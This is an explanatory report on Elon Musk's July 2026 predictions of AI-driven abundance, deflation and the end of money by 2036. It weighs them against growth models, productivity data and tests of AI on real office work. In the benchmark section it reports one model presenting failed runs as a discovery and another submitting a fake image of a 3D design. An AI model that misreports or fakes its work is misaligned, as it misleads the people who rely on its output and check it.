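# Elon Musk's July 2026 predictions of AI abundance, deflation and the end of money by 2036

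## What Musk predicted in the interview

In a filmed interview that The Economist, a British weekly, released on 23 July 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and artificial intelligence (AI) company SpaceX, predicted that AI and robots would make goods and services so plentiful that money would no longer matter by 2036. He also predicted that machines would do any job better than a person, that people would work only if they felt like it, that the government would send people cheques, and that prices would fall. Musk had said most of this before, some of it as early as 2023, but he had not given a date for the end of money.

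The other predictions depend on output becoming cheap and abundant first. Otherwise, new money for the cheques would push prices up, and people would still have to care about money.

### The interview

Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, interviewed Musk for about 90 minutes at Tesla's factory in Texas. It was his first extended interview since SpaceX listed its shares, according to the magazine's written account, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Trading began on 12 June and briefly made Musk the world's first trillionaire. SpaceX's value reached $2.6 trillion within days but had fallen to $1.6 trillion by the time the interview appeared. Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk said money doesn’t matter*, put his fortune a few days later at just under $700 billion, less than half its June peak. She also noted that X, his social-media platform, began rolling out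 a payment service called X Money in the same week.

Musk has a stake in the forecasts. Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot meant to do physical jobs designed for people, and SpaceX owns the AI model Grok. His predictions for the next ten years are therefore also predictions that his own products will succeed, and The Economist remarked that his optimism conveniently serves his interests. This is a reason to check his arguments closely, but not to think them wrong.

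Musk's economic claims fill about a fifth of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). They come in the first five minutes and in a longer stretch that starts just before the half-hour. The rest deals with AI safety, China, the war in Ukraine and European politics. Musk had made many of the same claims on podcasts, where, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* complained, hosts who admire him tend not to ask for specifics. Beddoes did, and several of the claims below are answers to her follow-up questions.

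### The claims in order

The 2036 date came from a round number in the interviewer's first question. Beddoes opened by asking what the world would be like in ten years if Musk succeeded. Musk replied, "10 years, so we're talking 2036," and they used that year for the rest of the conversation.

Musk first said he expected AI to far exceed the sum of human intelligence in ten years. He guessed that it might pass that sum in around five years, or about 2031, but did not say how the sum would be measured. He concluded that AI would be able to do everything better than humans, "apart from being human, perhaps".

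Asked what ordinary life would be like, Musk said the most likely outcome was an age of "amazing abundance" in which people could have anything they could think of. Beddoes asked how his companies would earn revenue in such a world. Musk replied that AI so far acts only on the digital world. To move matter it needs end effectors, the hands or tools at the end of a robot arm, and he thinks humanoid robots will supply them. He described an economy as the production of goods and services, and said vast numbers of robots with vast amounts of digital intelligence would therefore amount to a "quasi-infinite economy", though he gave no figure for its size.

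Beddoes tried again, asking whether Musk would be selling robots. "I'll make another prediction," he said. "Money won't matter in 2036." She doubted that the people who had bought his shares thought so. He argued that people want money only for what it buys, such as food, housing, transport and entertainment, and would have no use for it once machines supplied more of these than anyone could consume. She then asked whether his companies would sell the robots or keep them and sell what they made. He didn't answer, though the answer would determine who owns the abundance. He said instead that it would be vanity to imagine himself controlling an AI vastly smarter than he was, and that humans were unlikely to be in charge in ten years.

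Beddoes later cited a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within a few years, and asked whether Musk expected a similar pace. Musk went further, saying that AI would do any job better than any person, and would very soon do so for anything that people do at a computer or on a phone. He claimed that it already wrote software better than at least 90% of professional engineers, and he expected it to reach the level of Stockfish, a chess program that easily beats the best human players. Physical jobs would also require robots, and he agreed with Beddoes that humanoid robots were not yet capable enough.

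Musk predicted that work would then be optional, like growing vegetables at home when the shop sells better ones. He said some people would still grow their own, and their friends would find it a nice touch at dinner.

Musk said people without wages would live on "universal high income", his term for government payments large enough to give everyone a high standard of living without work. (The more familiar universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, usually meant to cover basic needs.) Pressed on where the money would come from, he said the Treasury should "just simply issue people checks". Beddoes objected that this would cause inflation. Musk replied that output would grow faster than the government created money, and predicted "that deflation will be the issue, not inflation".

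The cheques are the least developed part of the scheme. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, pointed out that Musk gave no amount, eligibility rules, funding source or timetable. Barrington also recalled that in February 2025, while Musk was the public face of a federal cost-cutting drive called DOGE, President Trump said his administration was considering giving Americans a fifth of the savings. The proposal circulating at the time promised up to $5,000 for each tax-paying household if the savings reached $2 trillion. The payments were never made. They would have returned money that the government had stopped spending, whereas the 2026 cheques would be new money.

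### The hedges

Musk qualified the forecast in several places, which short reports tend to omit. He called abundance the "most likely" outcome and said that a war could derail it. The transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) gives his worry as "thermonuclear war", which fits his next sentence, about World War III. The machine-made transcript of the full interview has "massive global pandemic" here, which is a mishearing.

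He conceded that people would need money between now and 2036. He twice predicted "a bumpy road", once when discussing job losses and once when Beddoes suggested that the politics pointed more towards revolution than an easy transition. Defending his record as a forecaster, he said his predictions come true, though "maybe not exactly in the timing that I thought". Soon afterwards he said that the "singularity", the point beyond which AI makes the future impossible to foresee, was less than ten years away, then changed this to ten.

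Beddoes reminded Musk that he had recently put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Musk said that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. According to the summary printed with the second transcript, he maintained his earlier estimate, but he neither repeated nor withdrew it in the interview.

Musk allowed that war could stop the abundance and that the date could slip, but he did not consider an outcome in which the machines arrive on time and most people get little from them. The closest he came was to mention a bumpy road, which he said would still lead to abundance.

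### Deflation, and who said "redistribution"

Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices. If a basket of ordinary purchases cost $100 last year and costs $103 now, inflation is 3%. A rise in the price of eggs alone isn't inflation, because other prices may have fallen.

Disinflation is a fall in the rate of inflation. If the same basket goes from $103 to $104 over the following year, prices are still rising, but more slowly.

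Deflation is a fall in the general level of prices. The price of the basket might drop from $104 to $102, for example. A fixed sum of money then buys more each year. This helps savers and hurts borrowers, who still owe the same number of dollars even though dollars become harder to get.

Musk predicted deflation, meaning that prices would fall, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reported it as such. His forecast is easy to confuse with disinflation, a milder view with much more support, in which prices keep rising but more slowly. When Musk predicted deflation in late 2025, Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’ …*, compared his forecast with the opinions of investors such as Rick Rieder of the asset manager BlackRock, and found that they generally expected AI to be disinflationary. Musk presumably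 expected deflation to happen before 2036, since prices can fall only while people still use money, though he didn't say so.

The phrase "massive redistribution" came from Beddoes, who asked Musk whether there had to be massive redistribution from people like him to the people losing their jobs, and whether he should pay more tax. In reply he talked about the cheques and, when she asked about revenue, about creating money "in the database". The Economist nevertheless wrote that he suggested large-scale redistribution of wealth may be needed to create the universal high income. Musk went on to say that he would probably pay "many trillions" in tax and was fine with it, which gives that reading some support. But in the same answer he said that taxation would become somewhat irrelevant along with money, and he never proposed taxing the owners of AI to fund the payments.

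### What "money won't matter" could mean

"Money won't matter" is a much less clear prediction than falling prices, because money has three functions and could lose one while keeping the others.

Money is a means of payment. A baker accepts it for bread because the landlord will accept it for rent, so neither has to find someone who wants to swap goods.

Money is also a unit of account. People state prices, wages, debts and taxes in it, so they can compare the price of a haircut with that of a train ticket, and a firm can work out whether it made a profit. A country could give up coins and notes and still state prices in dollars.

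Money is also a store of value, so people can earn it now and spend it in ten years. Inflation reduces what their savings can buy, while deflation increases it and makes money more useful for saving. Predicting deflation is therefore in tension with predicting that money will lose its importance.

Musk's comments to Beddoes concern money as a means of payment. If food and housing are freely available, nobody needs to pay for them. His retirement advice from earlier in the year concerns money as a store of value. He did not discuss money as a unit of account in the interview, and he still estimated his own future taxes in trillions.

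### How the date became 2036

Musk was talking about a "universal high income" by November 2023, when he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would be able to do everything. Taylor (2023) reported the exchange in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future where 'no job is needed'*. Musk began giving dates later, and for some time he gave them only for his predictions about work, not money.

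On 19 November 2025, Musk spoke at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. In an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), he wonders aloud what "long term" means, settles on "maybe it's 10-20 years", and predicts that work will be optional by then. A few sentences later, he says money will stop being relevant "at some point in the future", if one looks far enough ahead and AI and robotics keep improving. *Musk predicts 'money will stop being relevant in the future'* (Fox Business, 2025) quotes the same remark about money, also without a date. The full headline of *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (Rogelberg, 2026), first published the day after the forum, applies the 10 to 20 years to money as well. That reading is defensible because he had just given his idea of the long term, but he explicitly gave a timeframe only for work.

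Eleven days later an Indian podcast, People by WTF, released a conversation between Musk and its host, the investor Nikhil Kamath. Musk predicted that work would become optional in "less than 20 years", perhaps in as few as 10 or 15, and that money would disappear "long term" (The Singju Post, 2025). Royle (2025) noted in *Bad luck, six-figure earners* that Musk had set no time frame for when people would stop needing cash.

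Musk came closer to giving a date in January 2026, on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation. He said people need not worry about putting money aside for retirement "in 10 or 20 years" because it would not matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the remark in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, along with Musk's forecast that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Saying that savings will not matter is close to predicting that money will not matter, and the range he gave runs from 2036 to 2046.

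In March, at a technology conference called the Abundance Summit, Musk said that the world economy could grow tenfold in ten years and that money would lose its importance, according to Longport. The ten-year horizon applied only to the growth forecast, and he gave no date for the end of money. On 11 June, the day before SpaceX's shares began trading, Diamandis posted a clip in which Musk said that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future". Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being …’*, treated the conversation as recent. But StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* lists the identical sentence next to the tenfold forecast, so the clip was probably footage from March.

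Six weeks later, Musk gave 2036 as the date for the end of money. Beddoes had introduced the ten-year timeframe, but she had not asked when money would stop mattering. Musk made that connection himself. That year is at or near the early end of every range he had given in his predictions about optional work or retirement savings. Meanwhile, his date for AI surpassing all humans combined had moved slightly later, from 2030 to about 2031.

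On the Kamath podcast, Musk guessed that within about three years output would be growing faster than the money supply (the cash and bank deposits that people and firms can spend), and he agreed with Kamath that deflation would probably follow. That would put deflation at the end of 2028 or soon after, the earliest date among his predictions. He gave Beddoes no date for falling prices.

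## Abundance: could AI and robots multiply output within ten years?

Musk's forecast of abundance relies on a mechanism that growth economists take seriously. In standard growth models, output accelerates far beyond anything in the past if machines can do nearly every task that people do now, including building more machines. The ten-year deadline has much less support. To meet it, machines would have to take over nearly all work soon, including physical work, and mines, factories and power stations would then have to expand faster than they ever have in any large economy.

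### The mechanism

In Musk's account, AI does the thinking and humanoid robots do the physical work. Until now, a country that wanted more workers has had to wait for children to grow up or migrants to arrive. Factories can make chips and robots much faster than that.

A "quasi-infinite economy" needs robots to build more robots, though Musk didn't say this in the interview. Otherwise, the number of people available to build robots would limit the number of robots. If robots can dig the ore, run the smelters, assemble the parts and put up the power stations, each year's robots add to the next year's production, and the total grows like compound interest.

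### What a thousand percent would take

In The Economist's interview, Musk used a hypothetical increase in output of "a thousand percent" to illustrate why prices could fall even if the government created money. He gave no date for the increase, but it is close to his March forecast that the world economy could grow tenfold in ten years, so it is a reasonable benchmark for abundance by 2036.

An increase of 1,000% adds ten times the original amount, which leaves output at eleven times its starting level. If growth runs at a steady rate g for ten years, then

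(1 + g)^10 = 11, which gives g ≈ 0.27.

Output would have to grow by about 27% a year, doubling roughly every three years. Musk has promised more than this on X. Moneywise's *Elon Musk says AI will create so much wealth* quotes him as saying that output will be "orders of magnitude" higher and that everyone can have a penthouse. Two orders of magnitude is a hundredfold increase, which would require growth of 58% a year for a decade.

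The 27% figure also depends on the boom starting at once. If the world economy grows by 3% a year until 2030, it would then have to grow by about 46% a year for the remaining six years.

China's long boom is the usual precedent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts its sustained growth at around 10% a year, with single years of around 15%. At 10% a year, output takes about 25 years to grow elevenfold. China could also copy technology that richer countries already had. A few small countries have grown faster after finding oil, including Guyana, where growth exceeded 27% in several years of the early 2020s. But Guyana has fewer than a million people and could buy its equipment from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do.

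Suppose people consume four-fifths of what the economy produces and invest the rest in more machines. For output to grow by 27% a year, machines would have to produce goods worth their own cost in about nine months, even if they never wore out. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a study by two Stanford economists, starts its simulations of the American economy with capital worth two and a half years of output. In Musk's economy, machines would have to produce more than three times as much for their cost as that capital does, or people would have to invest a much larger share of output.

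### Why growth could accelerate

In the textbook account, output depends on technology, labour and capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. A common version is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because there is nobody to run the new machines. Doubling labour as well doubles output. Investment can double the machines but not the population, so labour holds growth back. AI and robots that fully replace workers would remove this limit, because investment could then buy labour too.

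Better technology would speed up growth further. Unlike machines, ideas don't have to be divided among their users. Once somebody designs a better battery, every factory can use the design. A larger economy can pay for more AI researchers, who find more ideas, which make the economy larger still.

New ideas also get harder to find, which works against the loop. Using an estimate of how quickly research has become harder in the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth still keeps accelerating as long as doubling all the physical inputs raises output by more than about 60%. Most economists would expect an increase of close to 100%, since a second copy of every factory should produce as much as the first. The condition is therefore easy to meet if AI can replace workers and people can expand every other input.

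Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti summarise it, growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, but tasks that are hard to automate may limit growth.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task a human can. It divides human work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines take over harder tasks. If there is no limit to how hard tasks can be, some always remain for people, and growth can stay near its pace of the past century. Otherwise, machines eventually take over every task.

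Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five years. Growth became about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual case, especially with the five-year timetable. Rich economies have typically grown by 2 or 3% a year, so growth ten times faster is roughly what Musk's prediction requires. But the timetables were assumptions, which Korinek and Suh took from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. They also found that a fixed supply of an input such as minerals could slow growth and eventually stop it.

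### The price of a digital worker

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that output could grow by more than 30% a year, even without new ideas, if digital workers were cheap enough. They estimated that hardware able to match one human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could expand its digital workforce fast enough to grow at that rate. The estimate is very uncertain. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, which is within the range they cite, growth that fast looks unlikely at 2023 prices, but they expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years.

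The $15,000 does not include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial welding robots that cost around $100,000 each. If every digital worker needed one, then by their formula the economy would have to invest about 83% of its output instead of 20%. A $30,000 robot would bring this down to about 43%, close to the highest rates that East Asian countries have reached. These figures overstate the investment needed for office work, which requires no body, but they show how much Musk's forecast depends on cheap robots as well as capable software.

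Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year, at about even by the end of this century. That is notable support for the mechanism Musk describes, but not for his date. Several of their replies to objections also give him less support than they seem to. For instance, they doubt that regulation could hold AI back for several decades, and they think 30 to 40 years is about the longest that the move to full automation could take. Such delays make little difference over a century, but a much shorter one would make Musk wrong about 2036.

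### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input that nobody can expand quickly and that therefore limits total output, however cheap everything else becomes. Suppose a factory makes chairs in ten steps, with ten workers on each step, and machines take over nine of the steps and do them instantly. If the 90 freed workers learn the remaining step, say upholstery, the factory has 100 upholsterers instead of ten and can make at most ten times as many chairs. If the freed workers can't or won't learn upholstery, the factory makes no more chairs than before.

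The chair factory is an extreme case because it needs every step in fixed proportion. In most production, people can make up for a shortage of one thing by using more of another. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the proportions are fixed. When it is one or above, an unlimited supply of some inputs can raise output without limit, even if the others stay scarce. The table applies the formulas of Jones and Tonetti and of Erdil and Besiroglu to an economy in which machines do nine-tenths of the work infinitely well.

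| Elasticity of substitution | Output if freed workers stop working | Output if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | unchanged | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over which cell of this table is correct. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu prefer a higher one, citing estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour. Both pairs rely on data from economies in which people did most of the work, so neither can predict with much confidence what will happen when machines do 90% of it.

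Musk's other predictions fit the column with the smaller numbers, which assumes that workers don't move to other jobs. He expects work to become optional, so people replaced by machines would have little reason to retrain for the jobs that remain. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no movement of workers, machines would have to take over more than 99% of the economy to raise output elevenfold, even if they were infinitely productive. His prediction of abundance therefore depends almost entirely on his claim that machines will do everything.

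Automating office work alone would not come close. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if AI did all cognitive work, which they value at a third of American output, with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%. That assumes their elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Output would rise by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and to about 3.4 times its old level with 0.75. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

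Physical tasks are the most obvious bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds them to an existing model of growth under AGI, based on the observation that machines often struggle with movements that people find easy. It finds that if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people keep some of the work even with unlimited computing power. Musk would reject that condition because he expects humanoid robots to do all such tasks, though he agrees that they can't yet.

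### Can the economy get around them?

The usual reply is that people find substitutes. When an input becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for ways to use less of it. Telephone companies replaced much of their copper wire with glass fibre, and the chair factory could sell wooden chairs instead of upholstered ones. AI might find such alternatives faster than human engineers do, in which case a limit that looked fixed would be temporary.

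This reply is convincing over several decades but less so over ten years, because somebody still has to test the substitute, build factories for it and replace the old equipment.

In some recent models, growth can also explode while bottlenecks remain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues, in which innovations in one field help others and growth can take off if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the conditions in Davidson's work on automated AI research as demanding.

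Jones and Tonetti tried to work out how fast bottlenecks might disappear by measuring how automation has spread in the past. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines took over in each period, a step they call heroic. They ran two simulations. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace of American private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

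In the second scenario, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even so, output would only about double by 2036. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Jones's essay, but notes that Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

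An optimist can answer that both simulations extrapolate from machines that could not think. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Some optimists' forecasts are close to Musk's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

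### Electricity, chips and construction

The Earth has enough energy and land for elevenfold output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that it receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and that cities and other built-up land cover only 1.5% of its habitable area. If output rose elevenfold with no gain in efficiency, energy use would rise elevenfold too, which is well within these limits. The difficulty is building the solar farms, power lines and factories in ten years.

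Musk accepts that AI already faces a shortage of this kind. He told Beddoes that power and cooling now limit AI slightly more than chips do, at least outside China, because companies make chips faster than utilities add electricity. He proposes putting data centres in orbit, where they can use sunlight directly, and expects chips would then become the limit again.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $41 billion. He projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would take about 3.6% of national output each year from 2025, a larger share than the country's railway, electrification or highway booms took. He considers access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion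 as progress in chips and models. Musk's predictions would also require spending on robots and on the mines and factories needed to make them, which these figures exclude.

Better software can get more AI output from the same chips and power. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, cite an estimate that new algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. AI could speed this up by doing the research itself. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI companies already use much of their computing power for experiments. Smarter AI systems doing this research might have to wait longer for chips to test their ideas. Limited data and the remaining human researchers could also slow them down.

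### What the economy shows so far

AI has not yet visibly sped up output growth. American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Their total output rose by 2.3%, less than a tenth of the rate needed for Musk's elevenfold increase. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. In manufacturing, where robots ought to matter most, output per hour rose by 0.4% over the year.

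Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that most of the recent improvement began before the current AI tools spread. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. They also expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. AI may therefore help solve leading problems in mathematics years before it does much to increase the production of goods such as houses and meals.

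Spending on AI has also added less to American output than its size would suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom alone had raised gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of a country's output, by only about 0.3%. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures cover only the effect of the extra spending, not any gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

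Furman's other figures are less consistent with Musk's predictions. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on building factories fell 22% over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs. An economy about to mass-produce robots would presumably be building more factories, though some of them might be in China.

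GDP may miss part of the gain because it counts free digital services poorly. This gives Musk's prediction only limited support, because he promised an abundance of food, housing and transport, which statisticians do count.

None of this rules out an acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that when tasks depend on each other, automating them at a steady pace produces slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear. Weak figures in 2026 are therefore compatible with a later boom, though they are not evidence for one. Each year of ordinary growth also raises the growth rate needed in the remaining years to meet Musk's prediction.

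### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, has long given some of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth. That year he calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, which would still raise output by only about 7% over a decade.

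Acemoglu's estimate is still low after two more years of AI progress. In June 2026 he expected a total productivity gain of roughly 0.55% over ten years, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He thought firms would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, enough to raise GDP by 1 or 1.5%.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* that two months later Acemoglu praised the models' advances in coding and mathematical proof, but said there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. Slow productivity growth supports him on adoption so far. His 5% figure is much less certain, because it is a judgement about what firms will find worth automating, and better models or cheaper robots could change that quickly. He said in June that huge gains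 would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near but Musk takes for granted.

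## Work: could nearly all jobs be automated by 2036?

Musk expects machines to take over jobs done at a computer or on a phone "very soon", and physical jobs once humanoid robots are good enough. AI could plausibly do most office work by 2036. Its results on real commissions have improved greatly in a year, though no model can yet do an entire office job without human help. Physical work is much less likely to be automated by then, because the number of humanoid robots would have to double or triple nearly every year for a decade, and Musk agrees that today's robots aren't ready.

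Partial success wouldn't bring the abundance he promises, because the tasks that machines couldn't do would hold back total output.

### Stockfish and the vegetable garden

Musk compares the future ability of AI at work to that of chess programs. In The Economist's interview he said that AI would soon write software better than 99% of engineers, and would eventually reach what he calls Stockfish level, after the chess program, where "there's just no way to compete". He suspected that Stockfish could beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years, even when running on a phone. A human colleague would not help a program that good, since even Carlsen would be more likely to spoil its moves than to improve them. Asked whether the same would happen beyond software, Musk said it would happen to everything.

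Chess suits machines unusually well. The rules never change, everyone agrees who won, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Most jobs have no such clear score. Even in games, general-purpose AI models are still some way from the level of the chess program Stockfish. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

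The gardening comparison is about what people will do once machines are better at the work. A gardener grows tomatoes for pleasure and can afford to buy them if the crop fails. A farm worker who loses a job to a machine also loses the wage, so work becomes optional only if the money comes from somewhere else. Musk's cheques are meant to provide that money.

Musk also told Beddoes that "computer" used to be a job title, and that whole skyscrapers were full of people working out things like the interest on bank balances. Hardly anyone would want that job now. The example shows that an occupation can vanish without lasting harm, but the people who did those sums could move to work that machines couldn't do, and Musk predicts that no such work will be left.

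### What AI can do at a computer

Standard tests of AI models tend to use tasks that are easy to mark, so a high score may be a poor guide to how well a model would do a real job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore tested models on its own employees' work. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and was given about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

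In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models, a mistake that someone who knew the subject had to catch.

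The result was the same with newer models. In November, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* However, Fable 5.1 could usually draw an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

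Epoch is a small research organisation, and much office work is more routine than designing experiments. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI run the Remote Labor Index, which covers a wider range of work. The index consists of 240 real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

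When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November. That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, or a doubling about every three months. The pace has to slow, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%, but this rise is the best evidence for Musk's "very soon".

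Some of the improvement came from how people set up the models. In the July round, a second AI played a demanding client, opened the finished files and sent them back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models.

The 240 projects were worth about $144,000, an average of $600 each. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded 16.1% of the time, each acceptable project would have cost about $930, more than freelancers charged on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same budget, the cost would be about $360. AI would then be cheaper than a freelancer, provided that checking the work cost less than the difference. But people still have to do the checking. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges, the judges overestimated one model's success rate nearly threefold. In one case, that model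 had submitted a fake picture of a 3D design, which a judge could detect only by opening the design itself.

Hinchcliffe warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI could take. A freelance project comes with a written brief and the files it needs, whereas employees often have to work out the task from old emails and half-remembered meetings. The AA-Briefcase test imitates this with multi-week projects and thousands of scattered files. Fable 5 led that test too but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Its successors would presumably do better, but the gap between 16% and 3% for the same model suggests that AI is much worse at the disorganized work of an ordinary office than at well-defined commissions.

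Musk's prediction should be easiest to meet in software, as Hong and colleagues found that models do best at well-defined tasks such as coding. But progress is uneven even there. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering.

### Has AI reduced employment yet?

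Total employment shows little sign of automation. Rogelberg cites a report by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which found no "discernible disruption" of the American labour market between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and October 2025. That is weak evidence about 2026, because in the month the report appeared, the best AI system could complete only one in 40 freelance projects.

More recent official figures also show no collapse in work. Total hours worked in American businesses outside farming rose about 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, because output grew slightly faster than output per hour. Such slow growth could hide considerable trouble in particular occupations, and AI is only one of many things that affect total hours. But if machines were already replacing workers on a large scale, total hours should be falling.

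Some companies say AI has replaced their staff. Fortune reported in May 2026 that Cloudflare, an internet services company, had cut a fifth of its workforce after record revenue, and that its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said AI had made an entire category of workers obsolete. One company's layoffs don't show how many of those workers found similar jobs elsewhere. Executives may also prefer to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

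Freelancers should feel the effects early, since clients can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from good news about AI and work. The larger budgets also don't show whether freelancers as a whole are getting more work, because clients may have stopped posting the small jobs that AI can do.

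### Why doing the task isn't the same as replacing the worker

Most jobs combine many tasks, and a machine that does some of them well may still need a person for the rest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he points out that in most jobs, using a computer is just one task among many. A nurse, for example, writes notes but also lifts patients and calms their families.

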